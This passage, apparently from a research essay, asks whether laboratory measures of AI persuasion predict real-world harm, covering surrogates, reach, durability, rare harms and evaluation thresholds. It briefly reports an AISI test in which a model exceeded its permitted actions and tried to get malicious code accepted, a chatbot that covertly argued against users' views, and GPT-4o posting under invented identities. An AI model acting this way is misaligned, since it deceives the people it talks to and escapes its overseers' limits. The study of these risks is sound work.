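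Larger effects in the laboratory tended to go with larger effects in the field. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the effects, was 0.73. With 21 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and the true uncertainty is greater because several pairs come from the same study. Coppock and Green calculated that the ordinary correlation would have been 0.80 if researchers had measured every effect without random error. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)* corrects this figure to 0.73, which by coincidence equals the rank correlation.

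This is a kind of trial-level association, since each point is a treatment, not a person. Unlike the petition experiments, it suggests that a measure that is easy to collect can rank treatments fairly well. But the treatments had little in common, and it may be much easier to tell a strong influence from a weak one across different topics than to tell which of two chatbots will cause more people to hand over their savings. The field outcomes also did not necessarily require much sacrifice or last long. In nine of the 12 field studies, researchers measured the outcome immediately after the treatment.

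The choice of studies may also exaggerate the agreement. Coppock and Green illustrate this with eight invented pairs of effects. The correlation across all eight is 0.14, but it rises to 0.76 if two of the pairs go unpublished. Nobody knows how many real comparisons between laboratory and field have gone unpublished, or whether they would show more or less agreement.

A larger review had similar overall results, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field*. Greg Mitchell, a social psychologist, examined 217 comparisons of lab and field results from 82 meta-analyses. Agreement was high overall but differed greatly between branches of psychology, and was by far the highest in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work. High average agreement across fields is therefore a poor reason to trust a particular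 measure of manipulation.

### What makes a cheap action informative

Economists disagree about how far laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. Coppock and Green describe an exchange in which Steven Levitt and John List argued that laboratory experiments distort behaviour because researchers watch the participants, the stakes are small, the choices lack a moral side, and the participants are often Western students. Colin Camerer replied that no replicated evidence showed that results from experimental economics generally fail to carry over. Both sides could be right if the answer depends on how closely an experiment resembles the situation it represents. For manipulation evaluations, four features seem especially important.

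**The study should test the same decision people would face in real life.** Some laboratory studies of elections let people spend tokens worth money to increase their party's chance of winning. Coppock and Green point out that an appeal to civic duty could get people to vote in a real election without making them spend more tokens, because the duty is to vote. Similarly, in a manipulation study, asking people to choose between two unfamiliar supplements may reveal little about whether they would stop taking a medicine their doctor prescribed, because choosing a supplement doesn't require them to go against a doctor's advice.

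**The measured action should cost about as much as the real one.** A person who gives away £1 to end an awkward conversation may refuse to give £500. Evaluators could randomly vary the amount requested to see how quickly the effect shrinks as the amount rises. If a chatbot raised the share of people who pay by 15 percentage points at £1, 9 points at £5 and 3 points at £20, evaluators would have little reason to expect any effect at £500. If the effect were 15 points at all three amounts, an effect at larger amounts would be more plausible, although £500 would still be far above the amounts tested.

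**The person should have something of their own at stake.** The phishing victims had their own accounts to lose, whereas the imaginary buyer of a fitness tracker lost nothing. A study bonus is somewhere in between, because participants own it but have only just received it and have made no plans for it. A bonus also can't reproduce the way being short of money can make people more vulnerable, as when someone in debt hears about an investment that would clear it.

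Participants should not think they are being watched, because they may then do what they think the researchers want, as with belief scales. They may also be more suspicious than usual, or assume that a university would not let a chatbot cheat them. These reactions can raise or lower the measured effect, so evaluators can't correct for them by simply adjusting it downward.

An action with all four features would often be as harmful as the outcome it represents. Simulated phishing avoids part of this problem by removing the consequence after the decision. Employees in the control group at UC San Diego Health who clicked on what they took to be a real link saw only an error page. An evaluator could in principle do the same with money, by letting a chatbot persuade someone to start a transfer from their own account and cancelling it before the money leaves. That decision would be much closer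 to a real loss than donating part of a bonus is. But participants would have to agree beforehand to some deception, which could put them on guard, and the attempt could still cause distress.

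## From effects in a study to harm in a population

Suppose an evaluation measured a costly action well and found that a chatbot made it more common. The result would still describe people whom researchers had paid to hold the conversation. The harm the same chatbot would do among the public depends on several other quantities, which a formula can keep track of:

expected harm = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts × chance that the changed behaviour causes harm × severity

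### Working through the formula

In the first petition experiment, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. If a campaign offered that conversation to a million people and all of them took part, as paid participants do, the campaign would gain 128,000 signatures (1,000,000 × 0.128). If only 2% started a conversation, it would gain 2,560. The total would be 50 times smaller even though the effect on each person who talks to the chatbot is the same.

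A signature seldom harms the signer, so the last three factors need a different example. An investment scam with the same reach, engagement and effect would lead 2,560 additional people to decide to pay. If payment is due a month later and 40% of the effect lasts that long, 1,024 of them pay. If half of those who pay lose £2,000 each, the total loss is about £1 million. If payment is instead made during the conversation, the effect has no time to fade, so all 2,560 pay and the loss is about £2.6 million.

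Most evaluations estimate only the effect per person, and uncertainty about the other factors multiplies. If evaluators know each of the six only to within a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 in either direction (2^√6). If all six estimates are too low by a factor of two, the true harm is 64 times the estimate.

Evaluators comparing two models can ignore the other factors only if the choice of model doesn't affect them. Suppose 2% of the people reached talk to model A, and it changes the behaviour of 10% of those who do. Model B is more pleasant to talk to, so 5% talk to it, but it changes the behaviour of only 6% of them. Per million people reached, A changes the behaviour of 2,000 and B of 3,000. A study that assigns every participant to talk to a model would nevertheless rank A as more dangerous.

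### Reach and the cost of attention

Most studies show people a message and measure the change, but the message's total impact also depends on how many people see it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which AI beat professional canvassers, notes in its discussion that exposure varies far more across digital content than persuasiveness per exposure does. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this its main argument.

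In a hypothetical example, one post changes the minds of 3% of its readers and reaches 5,000 people, while another changes the minds of 0.1% and reaches two million. The first persuades 150 people and the second 2,000. An experiment that showed each post to the same number of readers would rank the first higher, even though the second persuades more people overall.

The same arithmetic applies to comparing conversations with fixed messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British participants. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. A fixed message would therefore need only about one and a half times as many readers to match the conversation's total effect, provided people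 read it as carefully as they did in the study.

In *Exposure matters more than persuasiveness*, Downes (2026) comments on Tom Stafford's summary of the argument and draws two further conclusions: AI may matter mainly because it makes messages easier to spread, and a focus on fake news misses the wider influence of mainstream messages. Stafford worries that this way of thinking can treat people as passive consumers pushed around by persuasive forces. Downes replies that advertising and propaganda do work. The formula is compatible with both views, because people's own choices largely determine the share who engage.

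The exposure argument is about mass persuasion and is much less relevant to a fraudster who needs only one wealthy victim. Persuasiveness may also increase reach, since people may pass on what convinces them.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 participants, in which chatbots based on Claude changed opinions on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage about as much as videos by human advocates did. To estimate what it costs to get people to listen, the researchers then paid for real advertisements inviting people to talk with a chatbot.

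| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants from Prolific, a survey platform | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

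The last column is the cost divided by the effect, which for the first row is $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. "Persuaded" here means a person came to support a policy, such as lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Chen and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a vote, but they did not measure votes.

The chatbots' apparent advantage depends on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the video would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to about $340 to $530 per person persuaded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge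 that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta.

The engagement figures are more reliable because they come from observed behaviour. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. With a 5-percentage-point effect, those conversations would persuade about 57,000 people, or 0.04% of those who saw the advertisement.

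### Persuasion inside everyday chatbot use

Someone who controls a chatbot that people already use doesn't need to buy their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment on this case. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

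The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

This study is the best field evidence so far on how much engagement matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and let them use the chatbot as they wished. However, it covers only one kind of topic. Few people bring up economic policy while using a chatbot to draft an email, but someone worried about a lump or a debt may mention it every day. A less restrained chatbot could also introduce the topic itself.

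Even an effect of one percentage point could matter at scale. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and 1% of that is 1.2 million people. But the measured effect could be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance could move the result by about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction, before any adjustment for earlier attitudes. So this trial, though large by academic standards, can't distinguish an effect on over a million people from no effect.

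### How long effects last

Researchers have followed up only a few persuasive conversations with chatbots. The table shows how much of the immediate effect they found later.

| Study and measure | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): agreement with political statements | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues: average support for three immigration policies | Five weeks | 57% |
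| The same study: share who support one of those policies | Five weeks | About 38% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*: attitudes to British policies | Ten months (median) | 15% |

The second and third rows come from the same conversations, so the lasting share depends on what researchers measure. It also depends on who answers the second survey, and about a third of Chen and colleagues' participants did not answer it.

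Effects don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰), far less than the 15% in the last row. The studies differ in their models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests much of the effect disappears early and the rest fades slowly. An evaluator shouldn't extrapolate from a one-month follow-up in either direction.

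How long an attitude lasts matters less than what people do while they hold it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured both behaviour and well-being. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

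People followed serious advice almost as readily as trivial advice, and more than 60% of those who received the highest-stakes advice reported following it. Yet the conversations about problems had no detectable effect on well-being at follow-up. Participants who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, but the difference disappeared within three weeks.

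A later version of the study had 6,474 participants and added two newer models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to the Japanese news report *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* (山下, 2026), 75% to 79% followed advice about a problem, compared with 55.4% of the control group, again with no lasting benefit.

The trial measured nearly the whole chain for ordinary advice. People changed their behaviour, but at the fifth factor the trial found that this change did not detectably harm or help them. An evaluator who used advice-following as a surrogate for harm would have raised a false alarm.

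The trial by Luettgau and colleagues doesn't show that following a chatbot's advice is safe, because an automatic filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one such reply. In a million similar conversations, this would be about 9,600 people. The researchers were right to protect participants, but this means the trial can't show what would have happened to those 22 people. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have already planned to do what the chatbot suggested.

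### The dispute over real-world influence

If AI models persuade people better than professionals do in experiments, their influence might be visible in public life by now. Tadepalli (2026) looks for this influence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the AI messages had been effective, they should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

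A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it contacted, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is at most about 3,400 long conversations per million people contacted.

Tadepalli's third piece of evidence is OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

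Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy because participants volunteer their attention, tend to trust the AI, and may not hold their views strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the easy part. Simon considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

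The election results are weaker evidence than they look. The advertisements were made with AI, but the strongest experimental results come from conversations with AI. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polling errors also have many causes, and the final polls would already reflect anyone persuaded before they were taken.

More importantly, the formula predicts a swing too small to detect. Suppose a campaign texted every voter, 1.7% replied, and talking to the chatbot moved their support by 13 points, the effect Chen and colleagues measured immediately after the conversation. Even if that full effect carried over from the study, the overall swing would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, much smaller than the four-point polling error. The election result therefore can't show whether chatbots are less persuasive outside studies. The response rate is better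 evidence, and it supports Tadepalli and Simon's point that attention is important.

One reply to the sceptics is that only a few campaigns tried chatbots, and future ones may use them better. This would explain a small total effect, but not why so few of the people who received messages answered them. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots, which would give whoever controls the chatbot those users' attention. In the eight-week field experiment, though, even a chatbot with its users' attention had little effect on their political attitudes.

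Another reply is that successful influence is hard to detect. OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught, and an operation that comments on its own posts may be easier to catch than one that persuades people. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment on the ChangeMyView forum. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post through anonymous accounts with invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The accounts apparently changed more minds than 98% of human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile.

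This is a rare case in which an AI did better in the field than its test score suggested. But the two percentiles come from different measures, and people on this forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention. Poor detection makes the amount of covert influence uncertain, but it is not evidence that there is a lot.

AISI's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get jobs at Western companies, extremists using it to expand recruitment, and influence operations using it to produce content in many languages. In one of AISI's own security tests, a model went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

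As AISI points out, such examples don't show how effective AI influence is, but some of it does bypass the bottleneck that Tadepalli and Simon describe. An employer has to interview job applicants, and a software maintainer has to read proposed changes. Such attempts reach very few people, but nearly all of those people engage, and one success can do great damage. We can therefore infer little about these cases from evidence about voters who ignore text messages.

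The two sides disagree less about how persuasive AI is now than their headlines would lead a reader to expect. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional, and gives more weight to the lack of visible impact than to the experiments. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon become more persuasive and may come to exceed the best human persuaders. If it does, the effect per person will rise, but the effect on a population will rise by the same proportion only if people remain as willing to listen.

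The total also depends on what the AI replaces. If a voter talks with a campaign's chatbot instead of watching the campaign's equally persuasive video, the chatbot adds nothing to the total. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that researchers don't yet know how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion.

### Rare and severe harm

Small average effects are reassuring about elections, where the outcome depends on vote totals, but much less so about harms that fall on a few people.

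Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for advice and report their well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot convinces one person to stop taking an essential medicine, and his score falls by 80 points. Nothing changes for the other 9,999, so the average falls by 80/10,000, or 0.008 points. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group and a typical spread of scores (a standard deviation of 20), chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.55 points, nearly 70 times as large. If the other 9,999 people each gained a tenth of a point, the average would rise and suggest a tiny benefit. At the same rate, 10,000 people out of 100 million users would be harmed this severely.

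Looking for individual cases is better than looking at averages, but it also requires many participants. A trial with 2,302 people would have about a 79% chance of missing an outcome that affects one in 10,000. About 30,000 people would have to use the chatbot for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the outcome also happens without the chatbot, one case doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, and researchers must compare rates between people who use the chatbot and people who don't. To detect a doubling from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 people in each group.

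Luettgau and colleagues checked for harm to individuals. In each group, about 6–8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or got reliably worse, with no detectable difference between groups. But if the nine groups were equal in size, the control group had only about 256 people, so chance could produce a difference of around three percentage points. An increase of one percentage point would have gone unnoticed, although it would affect 10,000 people in every million.

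By design, the trial also excluded the most worrying situations, which are intensive use and use by people in crisis. It tested a single structured conversation in a general sample. Luettgau and colleagues mention high-profile cases alleging that chatbots contributed to severe distress, psychotic episodes or suicide. A transcript of what a chatbot wrote can't establish that it contributed, because it doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis.

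AISI goes further than the allegations, stating as fact in a description of its societal resilience work that widely available chatbots "have influenced young people toward self-harm and dangerous behaviours". This general statement includes no estimate of how many people were affected or how much the chatbots contributed.

Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that chatbots are good at recognising distress but frequently fail to refer users in crisis to sources of help. A missing referral could raise the chance that a conversation ends badly, but a count of manipulative cues would not include it because it is not manipulation.

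In fraud cases, the loss is usually easier to establish than AI's role in it. A bank record shows that a customer lost money, but not whether a person or a language model wrote the message. The phishing attacks that Oest and colleagues traced took place in 2018 and 2019, before today's chatbots existed. The false job applicants on AISI's list are a documented use of AI for deception, but the list gives no figure for employers' losses.

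Averages cause another problem inside the formula itself. Multiplying the average of each factor gives the right total only if the factors are unrelated across people. Often the people who engage most are also the easiest to hurt. In this invented population of a million, 1% are vulnerable, for instance because they are isolated or desperate for money:

| Group | People | Share who engage | Effect on those who engage | People whose behaviour changes |
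|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 10,000 | 50% | 20 points | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 1.5% | 1 point | About 149 |

The true total is about 1,149 people. Across the whole population, average engagement is about 2%, and the average effect would be 1.19 points if everyone took part. Multiplying those averages by a million gives about 236 people, roughly a fifth of the true total. Even with a perfectly representative experiment and accurate figures for average engagement, this calculation would therefore miss most of the harm. It would overestimate the harm if a chatbot mainly attracted people it can't influence, such as committed supporters of the cause it promotes.

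### Repeated use

Most experiments measure one conversation, but many users have hundreds, so a risk that looks negligible per conversation can be significant for a regular user. If each conversation independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm, someone who had a conversation every day for a year would face a risk of 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6%. Real risks won't be independent, because some people could use a chatbot for years without danger, while for others each bad conversation makes the next one more likely.

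Effects don't necessarily grow with repetition, as the eight-week political experiment showed. Harm can also come from using AI, without any attempt to persuade. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some asked other people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

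Every reply those users received could have been helpful and free of manipulation. Cue counts and belief scales would miss this kind of harm, because it comes from users talking less with other people.

The evidence is tentative. The effect on loneliness was small, and the statistical evidence for it was only moderate (p = 0.03). Participants also knew they had given up AI, and may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see friends. The difference persisted two weeks after they went back to using AI. If everyday use directly caused loneliness, some of the loneliness should have returned by then, so the break may instead have started social habits that lasted.

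Repeated use can also change what a measure means. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longitudinal studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Someone who tracked only how often users returned would conclude that they valued the chatbot more over time, but a survey of their enjoyment would suggest the opposite. In the same research, AI with moderate relationship-seeking behavior created the strongest attachment. Making a very affectionate chatbot somewhat less affectionate may therefore not reduce users' dependence on it.

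## How to check whether an evaluation predicts outcomes

To find out whether a measure predicts harm, evaluators would have to record both the measure and an outcome for many different chatbots. Technology companies face a similar problem when they change an AI product. They can score the new version quickly with an automated evaluation, but they care about what customers do, and they need an A/B test with real users to learn that.

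Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a company can safely skip the A/B test. Companies usually validate an evaluation by checking that its verdicts agree with human ratings, or that it ranks whole models as people do. An evaluation can pass both checks and still not show which changes help customers. Schultzberg therefore uses trial-level association, as medicine does, and treats each change to the product as a trial:

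1. Define a class of similar changes in advance, such as rewordings of the model's instructions.
2. For each past change, record its effect on the evaluation and its effect in the A/B test, with the standard error of each.
3. Remove the sampling noise and calculate the trial-level R².
4. Work out how large an effect on the evaluation must be before the company can act on it alone.

### Removing sampling noise

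Chance affects both estimates in a pair, because an evaluation covers a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of users. This noise makes the association look weaker than it is. How much weaker depends on the reliability of each estimate:

reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + noise variance)

Schultzberg's invented example is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. An AI judge decides whether each reply in a sample solves the problem. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem the agent really solves, with no handover to a human and no second contact within a week. Across past changes, the true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points) and the noise has a variance of 1. For the outcome, both variances are 0.09. The reliabilities are therefore 4/5 = 0.8 and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.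 If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that took this figure at face value might abandon a useful evaluation. To correct it, the company subtracts the noise variances, which it knows from the standard errors. The covariance, which measures how far the two effects move together, is about 0.465 here. It needs no correction as long as the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

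- Before the correction: 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24
- After the correction: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

The correction doesn't make every weak result strong. With the same reliabilities, the R² of about 0.03 from the second petition experiment would rise only to 0.08. The correction also needs a lot of data. Schultzberg simulated 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as true variation. The uncorrected R² was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected R² was nearly right on average, but was typically off by about 0.17 in a single simulation.

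### A threshold for acting on the evaluation alone

The company can now use past changes to predict what a new one will do:

predicted effect on the outcome = m_T + b × (effect on the evaluation − m_S)

Here m_S and m_T are the average effects of past changes on the evaluation and the outcome, 0.5 and 0.05 points in the example. The slope b is the covariance divided by the variance of the evaluation effects, 0.465/5 = 0.093. This variance includes noise because the new estimate will be noisy too. True effects on the outcome scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation σ of 0.216.

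Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk that a change it releases doesn't help customers. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero. The smallest evaluation effect that achieves this is:

threshold = m_S + (1.28 × σ − m_T) / b = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 2.94

This is a version of the surrogate threshold effect from medicine. The company releases any change that raises the evaluation by at least 2.94 points, drops any that lowers it by 3.02 or more, and sends the rest to an A/B test. Even with a true R² of 0.6, the company can decide only about 20% of cases from the evaluation alone. With an R² of 0.3, the threshold rises to 4.84 points and that share falls to about 3%.

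A company also has to estimate these quantities from its own records. In simulations with a 5% target, the rule released too many unhelpful changes in 20% of runs based on 100 past changes and in 6% of runs based on 400. The target covers only the direction of an effect, so a slightly harmful change counts the same as a disastrous one, which would be a serious omission in a safety decision.

### Biased judges

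Subtracting noise does not help if the judge's error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose the old version of the support agent gives 630 good replies out of 1,000 and the new one gives 650, a real improvement of 2 percentage points. The judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. In the last column, it passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar.

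| | Old version | New version, judged equally well | New version, judged slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies that pass | 567 | 585 | 565.5 |
| Bad replies that pass | 18.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 585.5 | 602.5 | 583 |
| Apparent change | – | +1.7 points | −0.25 points |

If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, its errors only make the improvement look smaller. But the improvement looks like a decline when the judge recognises good replies three percentage points less often for the improved version, and testing more replies makes that wrong result look more certain.

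People can detect the problem by labelling samples of replies from both versions and checking the judge's accuracy on each. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, a result of −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2.

Counts of manipulative cues can have the same error. A new model might appeal to guilt as often as its predecessor but more subtly. If the judge missed more of these appeals, the new model would look safer. Evaluators would need human labels for each model they compare, and people often disagree about borderline cases.

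### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on records from Upworthy, a website that ran 32,487 randomised headline tests between 2013 and 2015. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

The corrected R² was only 0.023. Noise can't explain this weak result, because the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The threshold for releasing a headline without a test was 134 points, but the largest possible improvement is 100. Every change would therefore have needed an A/B test, as it should when an evaluation predicts so little.

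The AI judge rated how informative a headline was, but the outcome was clicks, and a headline that reveals the story may give readers less reason to click. The result therefore shows that this rating predicted clicks poorly, but it doesn't establish the same for AI judges in general. Schultzberg also looked at ten types of headline change separately, but none had more than 27 examples, too few to determine whether the ratings predicted clicks for any of them.

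Persson and colleagues used the same archive but asked the same AI model to predict the click rate itself, which is closer to the outcome. In 417 tests comparing a headline that asked a question with one that didn't, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points on average. After the researchers converted the model's predictions using human data, the two best methods estimated the drop at 0.072 and 0.079 points. Chance could explain the gap between these estimates and the measured drop. This result supports asking a judge about the outcome of interest, but it concerns the average effect of one kind of change, so it doesn't show that the predictions could pick the better headline in a particular test.

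### When the relationship stops holding

The threshold applies only if the next change resembles the past ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, about predicting long-term results from short experiments. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works well only within one class of experiment. For example, a surrogate that predicts the effects of changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to how a feed ranks posts.

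Combining two classes can also create an association that exists in neither. Suppose that small edits to a chatbot's instructions lower both the evaluation and the outcome by 3 points on average, and that new models raise both by 3. Within each class, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If an evaluator pools equal numbers from each class, the difference between the class averages adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, so R² is 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. This high R² comes entirely from the difference between new models and small edits, so the evaluation still can't be used to predict which of two small edits will have the better outcome.

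This could easily happen in manipulation research. Newer models may both change beliefs more and cause more actions than older ones. A study that mixed models from 2024 and 2026 might then find a high R², even if belief scores did not predict which 2026 models were more dangerous.

A measure can also stop predicting an outcome when people try to improve the measure itself. One expert at the workshop described a platform on which activity after seven days predicts activity after 60 days. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, a developer who trained a model to leave belief scores unchanged might get one that influences people in other ways.

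Once a company starts releasing changes based on the evaluation alone, it stops collecting the data that would show if the evaluation no longer predicted outcomes. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, changes that greatly improve the evaluation score suddenly stop helping customers. The share of releases that don't help rises to 31%, against a promised limit of 10%. The company still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but a monitor checking those tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

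Schultzberg's remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would have released anyway. When the simulated company tested 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs. For manipulation, this would mean running human studies on some models that had already passed the cheaper evaluation.

### Combining several measures

To capture effects that a single measure would miss, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Researchers first use a data set that contains both the short-term measures and the outcome to learn how the measures predict it. They then apply the prediction to everyone in a new experiment and compare the treatment and control groups. In the simplest case:

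predicted effect = w₁ × (effect on measure 1) + w₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

The weights, w, come from the earlier data. In an invented example, each additional point of belief in an investment predicts a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share of people who pay, each point of trust in the chatbot predicts a rise of 0.3, and each point of felt urgency a rise of 0.1. A chatbot that raises belief by 2 points, trust by 15 and urgency by 10 would have a predicted effect of 0.4 + 4.5 + 1.0 = 5.9 percentage points. Belief contributes only 0.4 of those points, so a study that measured only belief could miss the danger.

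The prediction is correct under three conditions. First, the new experiment must assign people at random, or researchers must be able to adjust for how it assigned them. Second, the measures together must meet Prentice's criterion (surrogacy). Third, they must predict the outcome in the same way in both data sets (comparability). The last two conditions also apply to simulated participants. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index based only on clicks on informative advertisements, which would overestimate purchases from clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error.

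A test of the method used nine years of employment records from a Californian job-training programme. An index of people's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters, built with data from three other places, predicted that the programme would raise average employment in Riverside by 6.1 percentage points over nine years. The actual figure was 6.4. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7. But an index based on only one quarter predicted 1.1, so the index's accuracy depended on measuring for long enough.

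Other tests show errors in both directions. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index overestimates effects when an unmeasured trait, such as a trusting nature, influences both the short-term measures and the outcome. *Estimating long term treatment effects* compared the index with the results of nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an index errs on the side of caution.

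Companies' own results are more encouraging. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the surrogate index matched a treatment's measured effect on 18-month revenue once it included more than one month of data. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more tests outweighed the greater reliability of waiting for long-term results. That trade is sensible when the worst mistake is an unpopular feature, but much less so when a mistake could mean releasing a chatbot that persuades people to give up their savings.

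The experts at the workshop found that an elaborate index often did little better than a short-term version of the outcome. They preferred to learn the index's weights from experiments, which requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has measures. This suggests that evaluators who care about lost money should first measure small losses of money, and add attitude scales only if the scales improve the prediction.

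### What would count as a pair for manipulation

In a manipulation study, each condition would supply a pair of effects, one on a surrogate and one on a target outcome. Estimating R² precisely takes many conditions. If 30 conditions showed a correlation of 0.7 (an R² of 0.49), the approximation used for the petition experiments would give a 95% interval for R² from 0.21 to 0.72. With 100 conditions, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.62.

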